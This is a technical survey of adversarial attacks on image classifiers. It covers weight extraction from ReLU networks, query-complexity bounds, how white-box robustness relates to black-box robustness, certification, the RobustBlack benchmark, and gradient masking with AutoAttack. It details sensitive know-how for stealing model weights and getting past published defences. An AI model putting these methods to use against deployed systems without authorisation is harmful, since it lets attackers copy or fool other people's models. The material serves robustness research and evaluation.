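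They trained five networks on MNIST and five on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. Each network had 20 layers, with 256 neurons in each hidden layer. They then fed the networks random noise and recorded how often each neuron was active. In each layer, they looked for the neuron that came closest to always being active or always being inactive. The probability of seeing that neuron in its rarer state fell exponentially with depth.

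The number of queries the attacker needs depends on the probability p that each neuron is active. In a search of a million bends, the number found for each neuron was proportional to 2p(1 − p). At that rate, the attacker will find about 250,000 bends from a neuron that is active half the time for every bend from a neuron that is inactive on only one input in a million.

An attacker can ignore a neuron that is always inactive, because it contributes nothing. But an always-active neuron adds to every neuron in the next layer, so an attacker who leaves it out gets that layer's weights wrong, and the errors spread to later layers. Finding such a neuron's kink takes exponentially many queries if it switches only on very rare inputs, and is impossible if it never switches.

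The same paper gets around this with cross-layer extraction. A neuron that is always active behaves as a linear function, so its effect merges with the weights of the next layer. The attacker can estimate this combined effect from the next layer's bends, which are easier to find. The copy matches the target's outputs as long as these neurons stay in their usual state.

Such a copy is probably good enough for finding adversarial examples. Its gradients are right almost everywhere, and if an adversarial input happened to switch one of these neurons, a single query to the target would show whether the input still worked. The exponential scaling therefore applies to the 2024 algorithm and to exact recovery, and is weaker evidence that an attacker can't obtain a useful copy.

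### Trained networks, end to end

Ito and colleagues (2026) carried out the complete attack on trained networks using labels alone. They replaced the walk along the boundary with a calculation on measurements the attacker already has. A neuron contributes to the boundary's direction only on the active side of a bend, so over many bends, the cosine between the neuron's weights and the boundary's direction varies more on that side. In a test with exact measurements of 50 bends per neuron, this method found 506 of 510 signs in a network with hidden layers of 128 neurons, compared with 337 for the older method.

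The complete attack targeted much narrower networks, with 16 neurons per hidden layer. The table gives the total queries and the share of 100,000 random inputs on which the copy and the original predicted the same class.

| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.95% |
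| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.74% |

These networks have only about 14,000 weights. At 1,000 queries per second, the attack would take about two months on a network with four hidden layers and more than three years on one with six. The attack used nearly all its queries to collect bends, about 265,000 for each one. To measure the boundary's direction on one side of a bend, the attacker has to locate the boundary again along nearly all 784 input coordinates. The two extra layers add only 4% to the number of weights, but Ito and colleagues collected 20 times as many bends for the deeper networks. They didn't look for the smallest number of bends that would work, so the increase needed may be smaller.

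The agreement figures were measured on Gaussian noise, not on pictures of digits or clothing. Ito and colleagues suggest that the remaining disagreements may come from numerical errors or from neurons the attack missed because they were active on at most 1% of the noise inputs. Missed neurons can't explain the lowest figure, since the attack recovered all 64 hidden neurons of that network. In the six-layer networks, it missed between one and three neurons. Real images might activate those neurons more often than noise does, which would lower agreement.

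This many queries is hard to justify for an attacker who only wants adversarial examples. HopSkipJump also needs only labels, and 1,000 queries per image were enough for most CIFAR-10 images. At that rate, 5.3 billion queries would cover about five million images. The comparison is rough because the networks are different, but exact extraction would be worthwhile only for someone who planned to attack millions of images or wanted the weights for another reason. Approximate substitutes also need far fewer queries than exact extraction, in the thousands or hundreds of thousands.

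### Convolutional networks

The networks discussed so far are fully connected, so every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. Image classifiers more often use convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. A convolutional layer is equivalent to a fully connected layer in which each neuron has zero weights outside a small window and all the windows share the same values. Canales-Martínez and colleagues therefore expected their attack to work on convolutional networks without modification.

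Max pooling complicates this because it passes on only the largest of several neighbouring outputs, which creates additional kinks where two outputs tie for largest. According to *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), several teams solved this problem in 2026, some with full outputs and others with labels. At a tie, the attacker recovers the difference between two shifted copies of the kernel, and can work out the kernel from a set of such differences.

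Liu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the architecture. The vectors the attacker recovers at each kink are mostly zeros, and the pattern of zeros shows the layer's structure. The size of the non-zero block gives the kernel size, and the smallest distance between blocks gives the stride. Incomplete blocks at the image's edge show that the layer uses zero padding, and the largest distance between two tied windows gives the size of the pooling area.

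The method recovered the architecture exactly in every test, with either full outputs or labels. The smallest network, with two convolutional layers, took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes with full outputs. The architecture step adds almost nothing to the query count, because it reuses about 214,000 of the same queries. But all the networks were small. The larger of the two standard test models is a variant of LeNet-5, a digit classifier from the 1990s. A network that Liu and colleagues designed to include many kinds of layer reached only 89.3% accuracy on MNIST.

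### How far this is from deployed models

ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that is not large by today's standards, has about 25 million weights, roughly 1,800 times as many as the largest trained network that Ito and colleagues extracted from labels. It is also much deeper, with 50 layers, and depth makes rarely switching neurons a problem. The attacks also require several other conditions that real services often don't meet.

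- **Known architecture.** The attacks from 2020 to 2025 need the number and size of the layers. The work of Liu and colleagues suggests that this condition is the easiest to remove.
- **Unrestricted inputs.** The attacker may send any real number as a coordinate and take extremely small steps. A service that accepts ordinary image files allows only 256 levels per colour value, which is far too coarse for precise measurements of a kink.
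- **High precision.** The experiments generally use 64-bit arithmetic on both sides. Many deployed networks run at 16 bits or fewer to save time and memory, and rounding can blur the kinks.
- **ReLU or something similar.** A smooth activation function has no kinks, which would defeat the 2020 attack. Liu and colleagues list several more recent attacks that cover other activation functions.
- **Full outputs, for the cheaper attacks.** The figures in the low millions come from attackers who see unrounded scores. With only labels, the cost rose to billions of queries even for tiny networks.

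Some of these conditions may protect less than they seem to. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, cite an attack that recovers models despite rounded outputs by measuring slopes over longer distances. They themselves attacked TraintoDefend, a 2025 defence that trains neurons to have similar weights. Its designers expected similar neurons to switch together and so obscure each other's kinks, and existing attacks did not succeed within a 48-hour limit.

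Wu and colleagues found that the expected blurring hardly ever happened, since small test steps around the kinks that the attack located almost never made two neurons switch at once. The attack failed later, when it sorted its measurements by neuron. It treated two measurements as coming from the same neuron if about ten of the 784 weights agreed, which is often true of similar neurons. Comparing all the weights and the bias raised recovery of first-layer neurons, up to sign, from 0% to 100% in all six protected networks. These were small MNIST networks with full outputs, and the test covered only the first layer, which the defence protects.

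### The fewest queries that could be enough

Extraction may take fewer queries with better algorithms, so we can't tell from the figures above how many an attacker needs. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) looked for lower bounds that hold for any algorithm. They treat black-box and white-box attackers as the two ends of a scale measured in queries.

Their definition starts from the white-box error η, which is one minus the robust accuracy for changes of Euclidean length at most ε. The black-box attacker may choose q inputs and learn which of two classes the classifier assigns to each. The attacker must then commit to a perturbation rule, which maps every possible input to a changed version within ε of it. The query complexity is the smallest q that lets some attacker reach an error of at least η/2 with at least 99% probability over the random choice of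 training data. For example, if a white-box attacker can fool the classifier on 60% of inputs, the black-box attacker has to fool it on at least 30%.

The attacker in this definition knows the distribution of the data, the correct label of every input and the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. The only things hidden from them are the training examples and any random choices made during training. If they knew these too, they could train an identical classifier themselves and would need no queries.

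However, the definition doesn't let the attacker send more queries once they know which image they have to alter. Głuch and Urbanke modelled this on Papernot and colleagues' attack, which uses all its queries to train a substitute model. Square Attack and HopSkipJump send the target new queries for each image, so the bounds don't apply to them. Głuch and Urbanke accept that counting queries per image would be equally valid.

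### Theorem 1

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the query complexity:

q ≥ log₂ [ (1 − κ) / s ].

Here κ is the attacker's allowed probability of failure, which is 0.01 in the definition above. The value s is the largest share of the classifiers training could produce on which any single perturbation rule reaches at least half the white-box error, with each classifier weighted by how likely training is to produce it.

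The proof is by counting. An attacker who gets q yes-or-no answers can see at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and so can end up with at most 2^q rules. Each rule suits at most a share s of the classifiers, so together the rules suit at most a share 2^q × s. The attacker can therefore succeed with probability 1 − κ only if 2^q × s is at least 1 − κ.

Suppose no rule suits more than a 2^−20 share of the possible classifiers, or about one in a million. With κ = 0.01, the bound is log₂(0.99 × 2^20), or about 19.99, so the attacker needs at least 20 queries. The logarithm keeps this bound low even though the condition is demanding. For a bound of 1,000 queries, no rule could suit more than about one classifier in 2^1000.

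Transfer makes the condition even harder to meet. An attacker who knows the data distribution and the learning algorithm can train any number of substitutes without sending a query and build a rule that works on most of them. If this rule works on half of the classifiers that training could produce, s is at least 0.5 and the theorem's lower bound is at most one query. Adversarial examples often transfer between separately trained image classifiers, so the bound for these models may be close to zero.

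The bound also assumes that each query has only two possible answers. By the same counting argument, a target with ten labels could give up to 3.3 times as much information per query, which would lower the bound by up to the same factor. Exact scores would lower it much further.

### Nearest neighbours and concentric spheres

Głuch and Urbanke applied the theorem to two simple learning problems. In one, the data lie on two parallel line segments of length m, one for each class. The classifier has 2m training examples and gives each input the label of the closest one (the nearest-neighbour method). An attacker who may move an input by a tenth of the distance between the segments needs on the order of m queries, so the number of queries grows at least in proportion to the amount of training data.

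This is because the classifier's behaviour in one place depends only on the training examples nearby. A query at one end of the segments gives no information about the other end, so the attacker has to explore the boundary stretch by stretch. A linear classifier trained on the same data would be much easier to copy because its boundary is one straight line, which the attacker can find with two binary searches however large m is.

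This result is slightly weaker than the general definition suggests, because it applies to an attacker who must reach a share 1 − λ of the white-box error instead of half, with λ specified only as between 0 and 1. If λ is small, the attacker must almost match the white-box attacker, and an attacker with a lower target might need fewer queries. Głuch and Urbanke expect similar behaviour in more than two dimensions but prove it only for this task.

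In the other problem, the classifier decides which of two concentric spheres in d dimensions a point lies on, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. The classifier is a quadratic network, with one hidden layer that squares its inputs instead of applying a ReLU, and its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. In earlier experiments with d = 500, such a network had an estimated error of 10^−20, yet about half of all points had an adversarial example within a distance of about 0.18.

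For this problem the bound is of order d, again for an attacker who has to come close to the full white-box error. The attacker knows everything about the spheres except the directions in which the ellipsoid deviates from the ideal boundary, and by symmetry all directions are equally likely. Głuch and Urbanke prove the bound only for a simplified set of errors, a single cap-shaped region in a random position on one of the spheres. They conjecture that the errors of real quadratic networks are at least as hard to find.

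For quadratic networks, the upper limit on queries is probably of order d², because that many numbers describe an ellipsoid completely. For d = 500, the description takes about 125,000 numbers, so even in this simple case the attacker might need only hundreds of queries or hundreds of thousands.

### Accuracy and added randomness

Głuch and Urbanke also derive a lower bound on the number of queries that rises with the classifier's accuracy, which is unusual because researchers often expect accuracy and robustness to conflict. If the classifier's ordinary error is δ and its white-box error is η, the attacker needs at least log₂(η/3Cδ) queries. The bound requires that, at any point within ε of the data, training has at most a Cδ probability of producing a classifier that is wrong there, so the constant C limits how unevenly the errors fall.

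If C is 1, a classifier with an error of 10^−20 and a white-box error of one half requires at least 64 queries. Few classifiers are close to that accurate. For a classifier that is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs and that a white-box attacker can fool every time, the bound is three queries. Intuitively, an attacker who knows the task but not the classifier can only guess where its mistakes are, which is easy when mistakes are common.

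Finally, they describe a defence that works on top of any two-class classifier. It adds randomness to the decision boundary, so the attacker has more to find out, and it at most doubles the ordinary error. The attacker then needs a number of queries of order

D / (√d · ε),

where D is the distance between the classes and ε is again the largest allowed change. Głuch and Urbanke write that a similar defence with a guarantee exponential in d would arguably solve the problem of adversarial examples, but this one is far from that. Images of CIFAR-10 size have 3,072 coordinates between 0 and 1, so no two of them can be more than √3,072, or about 55.4, apart. Changing every coordinate by the usual 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74. Even if the classes were as far apart as possible, the formula would give 55.4 / (55.4 × 1.74), or about 0.6 of a query, before the unspecified constant. The guarantee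 becomes useful only for changes much smaller than those that attackers normally make.

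## What white-box robustness implies about weaker attackers

The proven lower bounds on the number of queries an attack needs are too low to protect an image classifier. A defender who wants a guarantee can instead prove robustness to white-box attacks. If an image has no adversarial example within the perturbation set, no attacker can find one, regardless of what they know or how many queries they send.

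### The simulation argument

A white-box attacker can run any query attack on their own copy of the model, without contacting the target. The copy returns the same answers as the target would, so the attack leads to the same inputs and the same altered image. A white-box attacker can therefore achieve anything a black-box attacker can.

Let R_white be a model's robust accuracy against the best possible white-box attacker, and R_black its robust accuracy against the best possible black-box attacker. Then

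R_white ≤ R_black.

If R_white is 40%, the model classifies at least 40% of inputs correctly under any black-box attack. Its accuracy may be higher, because a black-box attacker can run out of queries. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues describe white-box attacks as "a strict super-set of black-box attacks" in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

Robust accuracy counts an input only if no allowed change makes the model wrong, so this ordering follows from the definition. The simulation argument shows that the ordering also holds between attackers with limited computing time, because the white-box attacker needs only as much time as the black-box attacker, plus the time to run the model once per query. Robust accuracy doesn't take computing time into account. As *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out, a defence is no more robust if finding an adversarial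 example takes ten seconds instead of one.

The white-box attacker must also have everything else that the black-box attacker uses, such as substitute models. If the target adds fresh noise to each answer, the white-box attacker can add noise from the same distribution to the private copy's answers, and the attack succeeds equally often. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an owner who instead adds one secret random vector, chosen in advance, to every output. An attacker with only the weights can't reproduce the target's answers, while an attacker with queries can. In that case, the argument holds only if the white-box attacker knows the vector or may also query the target.

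### Three conditions

The two attackers also have to face the same task, which means the same perturbation set, the same inputs and the same complete system.

When the perturbation sets differ, a black-box attacker can succeed where a white-box attacker fails. No white-box attacker can flip the three-input classifier's label with changes of at most 0.08 per coordinate, but a black-box attacker who may change each coordinate by 0.1 can do it after four queries. Similarly, robustness to pixel changes of at most 8 levels out of 255 guarantees nothing about rotations, because rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change many pixels by far more than that. Carlini and colleagues say that robustness to norm-bounded changes does not imply robustness to more realistic attackers, but that a model without the former will almost certainly not be robust to those attackers either.

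Robust accuracy is also an average over particular inputs. If it is 40% on 10,000 test images, an attacker who can choose which image to alter can pick one of the 6,000 on which the model fails under attack and succeed every time. The figure also does not measure robustness on images outside the test set. Even a proof of robustness generally covers only the specific examples checked. Carlini and colleagues consider this a key limitation because defenders care about how the model treats new inputs.

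The third condition is easy to overlook because a deployed model is usually one part of a larger system. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini write the system as S = f ∘ t, where t is the preprocessing (such as cropping, resizing or compression) and f is the classifier. Suppose t doubles every coordinate before the three-input classifier receives it. A user who sends (0.1, 0.15, 0.2) gets the classifier's answer for (0.2, 0.3, 0.4), which scores 0.3. An attacker who changes each coordinate by 0.05 changes the classifier's input by 0.1, which flips the label even though the classifier is robust to changes of 0.08.

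A more practical attack exploits image scaling. Networks such as ResNet take images of 224 × 224 pixels, so a service has to shrink larger ones. If it shrinks a 2,240 × 2,240 photograph by keeping one pixel from each 10 × 10 block, an attacker can control the network's entire input by replacing those pixels, which make up only 1% of the photograph. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) describes attacks of this type, in which the altered image still looks like the original but shrinks to a different picture. A perfectly robust classifier would not help, because it would correctly label the different picture. The attack relies on large changes to a few pixels, because if no pixel of the photograph could change by more than ε, no pixel of the shrunken image could either.

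*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* presents a black-box attack that exploits weaknesses in the scaling step and the classifier together, and finds most existing defences of the scaling step ineffective against it. Preprocessing can also hinder an attacker. Sitawarin and colleagues found that adding one preprocessor made leading label-only attacks up to seven times less effective, because preprocessing can turn different images into the same classifier input. An attacker who knows the preprocessor can do much better.

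A defence is part of the system, so a white-box attacker must know about it too. Athalye and Carlini's 2018 paper *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* criticised papers that claimed white-box security against an attacker who did not know about the defence. Such an attacker has the weights of the undefended classifier but can't simulate queries to the defended one, so the simulation argument does not apply.

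### Certificates and test results

The inequality concerns true robust accuracy, which researchers can rarely compute for a deep network. They can bound it from below with proofs and from above with attacks.

A certificate is a proof that no change in the perturbation set alters the model's label for a given input. The limit on how far the three-input classifier's score can fall at ε = 0.08 is a simple example. For a deep network, a common method is to calculate the range of each neuron's possible values, one layer at a time. If the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the input is robust. The proof does not depend on gradients, queries or any other method of attack, so it covers every attacker limited to that perturbation set.

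The method can fail to certify a robust input because it ignores how neurons' values depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between −1 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but the method uses only their ranges, so it allows any difference from −2 to 2. A verifier like this is sound but not complete, meaning that every input it certifies is robust but it fails to certify some robust inputs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that an attack used as a verifier is complete but not sound. If a tester calls an input robust whenever the attack fails, they will never reject a robust input, but they may accept a vulnerable one.

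The three figures therefore come in a fixed order:

certified robust accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy.

Training a network to be certifiable can reduce its accuracy. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way had 66.3% ordinary accuracy, compared with 87.3% for one adversarially trained with PGD. Under a white-box attack at 8/255, their robust accuracies were 34.3% and 48.3%, respectively. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the certifiable network, which was trained to resist changes of only 2/255.

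A certificate also has to describe the system that runs. Verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic with rounding down, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks that behave normally in theory but differently on particular hardware or software. The networks misled every verifier the team tested. This attack requires someone to tamper with the network before its owner certifies it. In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding probably matters only for inputs whose scores are almost tied.

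### A case with three different figures

Suppose a perfect attacker could make a model misclassify 60 out of 100 images, so the model's true robust accuracy is 40%. PGD succeeds on 40 of the 100, which gives a measured robust accuracy of 60%, and a query attack succeeds on 50, which gives 50%.

These results are consistent with the simulation argument. Both measurements are above 40%, as upper bounds should be. The argument implies that true white-box robust accuracy is below black-box robust accuracy, but not that a PGD score must be below a query attack's score.

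The white-box test was still misleading. Anyone who took its 60% as a lower bound on accuracy against weaker attackers would have expected a query attack to succeed on at most 40 images, but it succeeded on 50. PGD had failed on at least ten of those. A white-box attacker could have found them by running the query attack on a private copy of the model, so the tester should have included that attack in the white-box evaluation.

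Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack tried. In this example, the combined robust accuracy depends on how many images both attacks break, which the separate averages for each attack don't show. If the query attack breaks 50 images, including all 40 that PGD breaks, the combined robust accuracy is 50%. Because only 60 images are vulnerable, the overlap could be as small as 30. In that case the two attacks together break all 60, and the combined figure equals the true robust accuracy of 40%.

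Carlini and colleagues also write that white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers. That is true of a certificate but not of a PGD score. They allow for this in their checklist, where they advise testers to run gradient-free attacks too and to treat any that outperform gradient-based attacks as strong evidence of gradient masking. This has happened with several published defences.

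### Why the converse fails

Surviving black-box attacks is much weaker evidence of robustness to white-box attacks, because the black-box attacker may have failed only for lack of information. At ε = 0.1, for example, the three-input classifier survives seven in eight attacks with guessed directions but fails against every white-box attack.

Dong and colleagues measured gaps nearly as large on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their undefended network kept 70.3% accuracy under a transfer attack and 0% when they ran the same attack on its own weights. The transfer attack used an adversarially trained network as its substitute, which is often a poor choice against an ordinary target, so a better substitute would probably have lowered the 70.3%. Query attacks with up to 20,000 queries also reduced the network's accuracy to 0%.

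The most striking case is random self-ensemble, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions. The table compares it with a network adversarially trained with PGD. Of the attacks in the table, BIM is a white-box attack almost identical to PGD, and the other three are score-based query attacks.

| Attack | Random self-ensemble | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
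| None | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| NES | 79.7% | 65.5% |
| SPSA | 78.7% | 61.1% |
| NATTACK | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| BIM | 23.5% | 48.3% |

The randomised network is the more robust of the two against NES, a query attack, but much the less robust against BIM, a white-box attack. The network's noise can easily hide the small differences in score that NES relies on, whereas a white-box attacker can average the gradient over many draws of the noise. NATTACK, a query attack that searches for a distribution of adversarial inputs instead of estimating a gradient, also did far better than NES. So surviving one query attack does not guarantee surviving another. Similarly, the learning rates that help against transfer attacks can hurt against query attacks.

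Researchers in 2018 disagreed about how often defences that fail against white-box attacks still withstand black-box ones. Uesato and colleagues thought that much of the reported progress against white-box attacks was illusory but that defences against black-box attacks had improved. In Athalye and Carlini's experience, defences that failed against white-box attackers tended to fail against black-box ones too. The two groups may have had different attackers in mind. Uesato and colleagues cited a competition in which attackers had no access to the model and did not know which defence it used. Athalye and Carlini assumed an attacker who knows the defence and lacks only its exact parameters. Surviving black-box attacks is stronger evidence of white-box robustness when the attacker knows more.

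### The RobustBlack benchmark

The simulation argument gives a bound, but it does not show whether better white-box robustness brings better black-box robustness in practice. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested this on 5,000 ImageNet images with 13 black-box attacks. The abstract lists eight defences, but the main comparison has nine defended models and adds a fourteenth attack. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 4/255.

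Most of the attacks were transfer attacks. Square Attack and the label-only attack SignFlip had 1,000 queries per image. The two hybrid attacks were BASES and TREMBA. BASES attacks ten substitutes at once and uses the target's answers to adjust the weight given to each. TREMBA trains a generator of adversarial changes on four substitutes, then searches the generator's inputs with about 4,000 queries.

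The best-known result is for LGV, a transfer attack that retrains a substitute at a high learning rate, saves many versions of it and attacks them in turn. Its success rate was 87.39% against an ordinary ResNet-50 and 2.17% against a ResNet-18 that Salman and colleagues had adversarially trained in 2020. These networks differed in architecture as well as training, but success rates were also much lower against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than against an ordinary one. BASES fell from 81.08% to 2.83%, TREMBA from 89.56% to 3.56%, and LGV from 90.11% to either 1.33% or 2.92%, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses. Square Attack fell least, from 79.04% to 16.06%.

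Quadrupling the attackers' computation helped only a little. TREMBA's success rate against the defended ResNet-50 rose to 5.24%, and BASES did not improve. Raising the perturbation limit from 4/255 to 16/255 helped more, and TREMBA's success rate then reached 32.67%. Results at 4/255 are therefore a poor guide to how well an attacker would do at 16/255.

### Does white-box robustness predict black-box robustness?

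The next table compares the success rates of AutoAttack, the standard white-box test, and three black-box attacks. The two ResNets had plain adversarial training. The newer models also had pretraining and heavy data augmentation (training on many altered copies of each image).

| Target | AutoAttack | Square Attack | TREMBA | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.06% | 2.36% |
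| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 3.56% | 2.83% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.34% | 1.38% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 8.71% | 1.14% | 0.96% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.47% | 1.16% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.25% | 1.26% |

AutoAttack had the highest success rate on all nine models, partly because it includes Square Attack as its black-box component. A more informative result is that Square Attack's success rate stayed between 32% and 41% of AutoAttack's while both fell by about half. Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness. The evidence supports this for adversarially trained image classifiers, but the nine models are not all independent. Three came from Salman and colleagues, and four came from another group that used one training recipe.

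White-box success rates can bound black-box success rates without correctly predicting which model will better resist a black-box attack. One model combines a robust network with an ordinary one. AutoAttack succeeded against it only 25.48% of the time, the lowest rate of all the models. BASES succeeded 4.77% of the time, which is well below that bound but about twice its rate against the much weaker ResNet-18. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network makes the model vulnerable to attacks computed on ordinary substitutes.

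Among the newest models, black-box robustness stopped improving. Moving from ConvNeXt-B to the larger ConvNeXt-L lowered AutoAttack's success rate by two percentage points, while TREMBA's rose from 1.34% to 1.47%. Djilani and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns. It may only mean that the black-box attacks' success rates were already too low to fall much further, and a tenth of a percentage point is at most five images.

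### Robust substitutes

The low transfer rates also depended on attackers using ordinary substitutes. Djilani and colleagues repeated the attacks with adversarially trained substitutes. Each cell below shows the success rate with ordinary substitutes first and with adversarially trained ones second. GHOST is a transfer attack that makes small random changes to its substitute at each step.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-18 | Robust Swin-L |
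|---|---|---|---|
| BASES | 81.08% → 17.94% | 2.36% → 11.95% | 1.26% → 12.55% |
| GHOST | 49.36% → 17.95% | 1.13% → 14.15% | 0.53% → 8.16% |
| LGV | 87.39% → 81.34% | 2.17% → 2.78% | 1.10% → 1.57% |

BASES became ten times as successful against Swin-L, so the earlier test had badly understated what a black-box attacker could do. Its 12.55% success rate is still less than half of AutoAttack's 25.98%. The attacker had an unusually good substitute, because the ensemble included Swin-B, a smaller model from the same group with the same training recipe. An attacker might do worse against a model whose training recipe is private.

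LGV gained little because its retraining destroys the substitute's robustness. Its retrained substitutes had 0% robust accuracy, compared with about 52% for GHOST's. Measurements on 1,000 images support this explanation, since robust targets' gradients were closer to those of robust substitutes than to those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. Awad and colleagues did not have this evidence when they argued that robust models share weaknesses.

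Across all the attacks, robust substitutes raised success against robust targets by about 6 points on average and lowered it against the ordinary ResNet-50 by about 35 points. The attacker therefore benefits from knowing whether the target is robust. BASES might not need this knowledge if its ensemble included both robust and ordinary substitutes, since it could use the target's outputs to adjust their weights.

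## When black-box attacks beat white-box attacks

AutoAttack beat every black-box attack on RobustBlack's defended models, but on other models black-box attacks find adversarial examples that the best gradient-based attacks miss. The usual cause is gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker but its adversarial examples still exist.

### A classifier with no useful gradient

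Take the three-input classifier again, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and the input (0.2, 0.3, 0.4), and suppose every input has two decimal places. As a defence, the owner rounds each coordinate to the nearest 0.01 before the classifier receives it. The rounding changes none of the inputs, so the system gives the same answers as before. The input (0.1, 0.4, 0.3) still scores −0.05 and is still an adversarial example at ε = 0.1.

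However, the gradient is now 0. Rounding is a step function, flat except where it jumps, so a tiny change to a coordinate doesn't change the score at all. PGD moves by the sign of the gradient, which is also 0, so it never leaves the original input. A tester who ran only PGD would conclude that the model was robust.

An attacker who can see the model's scores can get round the defence. Raising the first coordinate by 0.01 gives a score of 0.32 and lowering it gives 0.28, so the slope is 0.04/0.02 = 2. At two queries per weight, the attacker can recover all three weights with six queries. But the step has to be large enough. With ZOO's usual step of 0.0001, both queries would round to the same input and the measured slope would be 0.

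White-box attackers can fix their attack too. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner run the system with the rounding, but treat the rounding as if it did nothing when they compute the gradient. In this example, the gradient is then (2, −1, 0.5), and PGD works as it did without the defence. For preprocessors that change their inputs more, they compute the gradient using a smooth function that behaves similarly to the preprocessor.

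A model can also mask its gradients by being very confident. The gradient of the usual training loss, cross-entropy, shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. If the raw score of the correct class is at least 200 higher than any other, every other class has a probability of at most about 10^−87. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to 0, so the gradient becomes exactly 0. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant can produce this effect without changing its predictions. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 defence with this problem. An improved version of PGD lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, but the same method with a different loss lowered it to 41.16%.

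Training can produce gradient masking unintentionally. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) trained a CIFAR-10 network on examples from the fast gradient sign method, with changes of up to 16/255. The network's accuracy on unmodified images was 71%. When Gomes attacked it with the same single-step white-box method at 8/255, its accuracy rose to 77%. The black-box attack SPSA reduced it to 1%, and the white-box attack PGD reduced it to 0%. In networks like this, the loss climbs steeply very close to the image and then drops, so one large step overshoots the peak.

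### The 2018 diagnostic

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Attacks adapted to each defence reduced six of the seven to between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh to 55%. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, kept 47% and 15% accuracy.

The same paper lists warning signs for testers. One is that black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, which means the white-box attacks were too weak. Another is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of its changes. Such an attack could turn every image the same shade of grey, and no classifier could then tell them apart.

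The black-box check can reveal a flawed white-box evaluation but can't rule one out, because a black-box attack can fail for the same reason as PGD. Gomes tested two published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, at 8/255. Adversarial Interpolation kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD and 73.0% under SPSA, and Feature Scatter kept 67.5% and 67.0%. Comparing those figures would have revealed no problem, but AutoAttack reduced both models to 39.0%. SPSA follows an estimate of the gradient, so a loss surface that makes PGD fail can make SPSA fail too. The unlimited attack did hint at a problem with Adversarial Interpolation, which still had 4% accuracy when it should have had none.

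### Square Attack inside AutoAttack

Croce and Hein made a black-box attack part of AutoAttack, the standard robustness test. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

- **Two versions of PGD** that choose their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε and halve them when progress stalls, for example when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss. They then continue from the best point so far.
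- **FAB**, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- **Square Attack**, which needs no gradient. It gets 5,000 queries per image.

One of the two versions of PGD uses cross-entropy as its loss. The other uses the correct class's lead over the second-highest-scoring class, divided by its lead over the third-highest. This ratio is 100/200 = 0.5 for scores of 200, 100 and 0, and the same for scores of 2, 1 and 0, so scaling up a model's scores can't hide its gradients. Across 43 defended models, an untargeted form of this loss lowered average robust accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53%.

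The next table gives robust accuracy for seven defended models, each named after the lead author of the paper that proposed it. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The attacks could perturb inputs by up to 0.3 on MNIST and about 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Model | PGD, cross-entropy | Best of the three white-box attacks | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry | 90.57% | 90.57% | 88.56% |
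| MNIST, Atzmon | 99.10% | 94.16% | 90.86% |
| MNIST, Jang | 94.05% | 93.56% | 88.00% |
| CIFAR-10, Xiao | 39.99% | 32.34% | 20.44% |
| CIFAR-10, Pang | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% |
| CIFAR-10, Chan | 2.06% | 0.53% | 71.43% |

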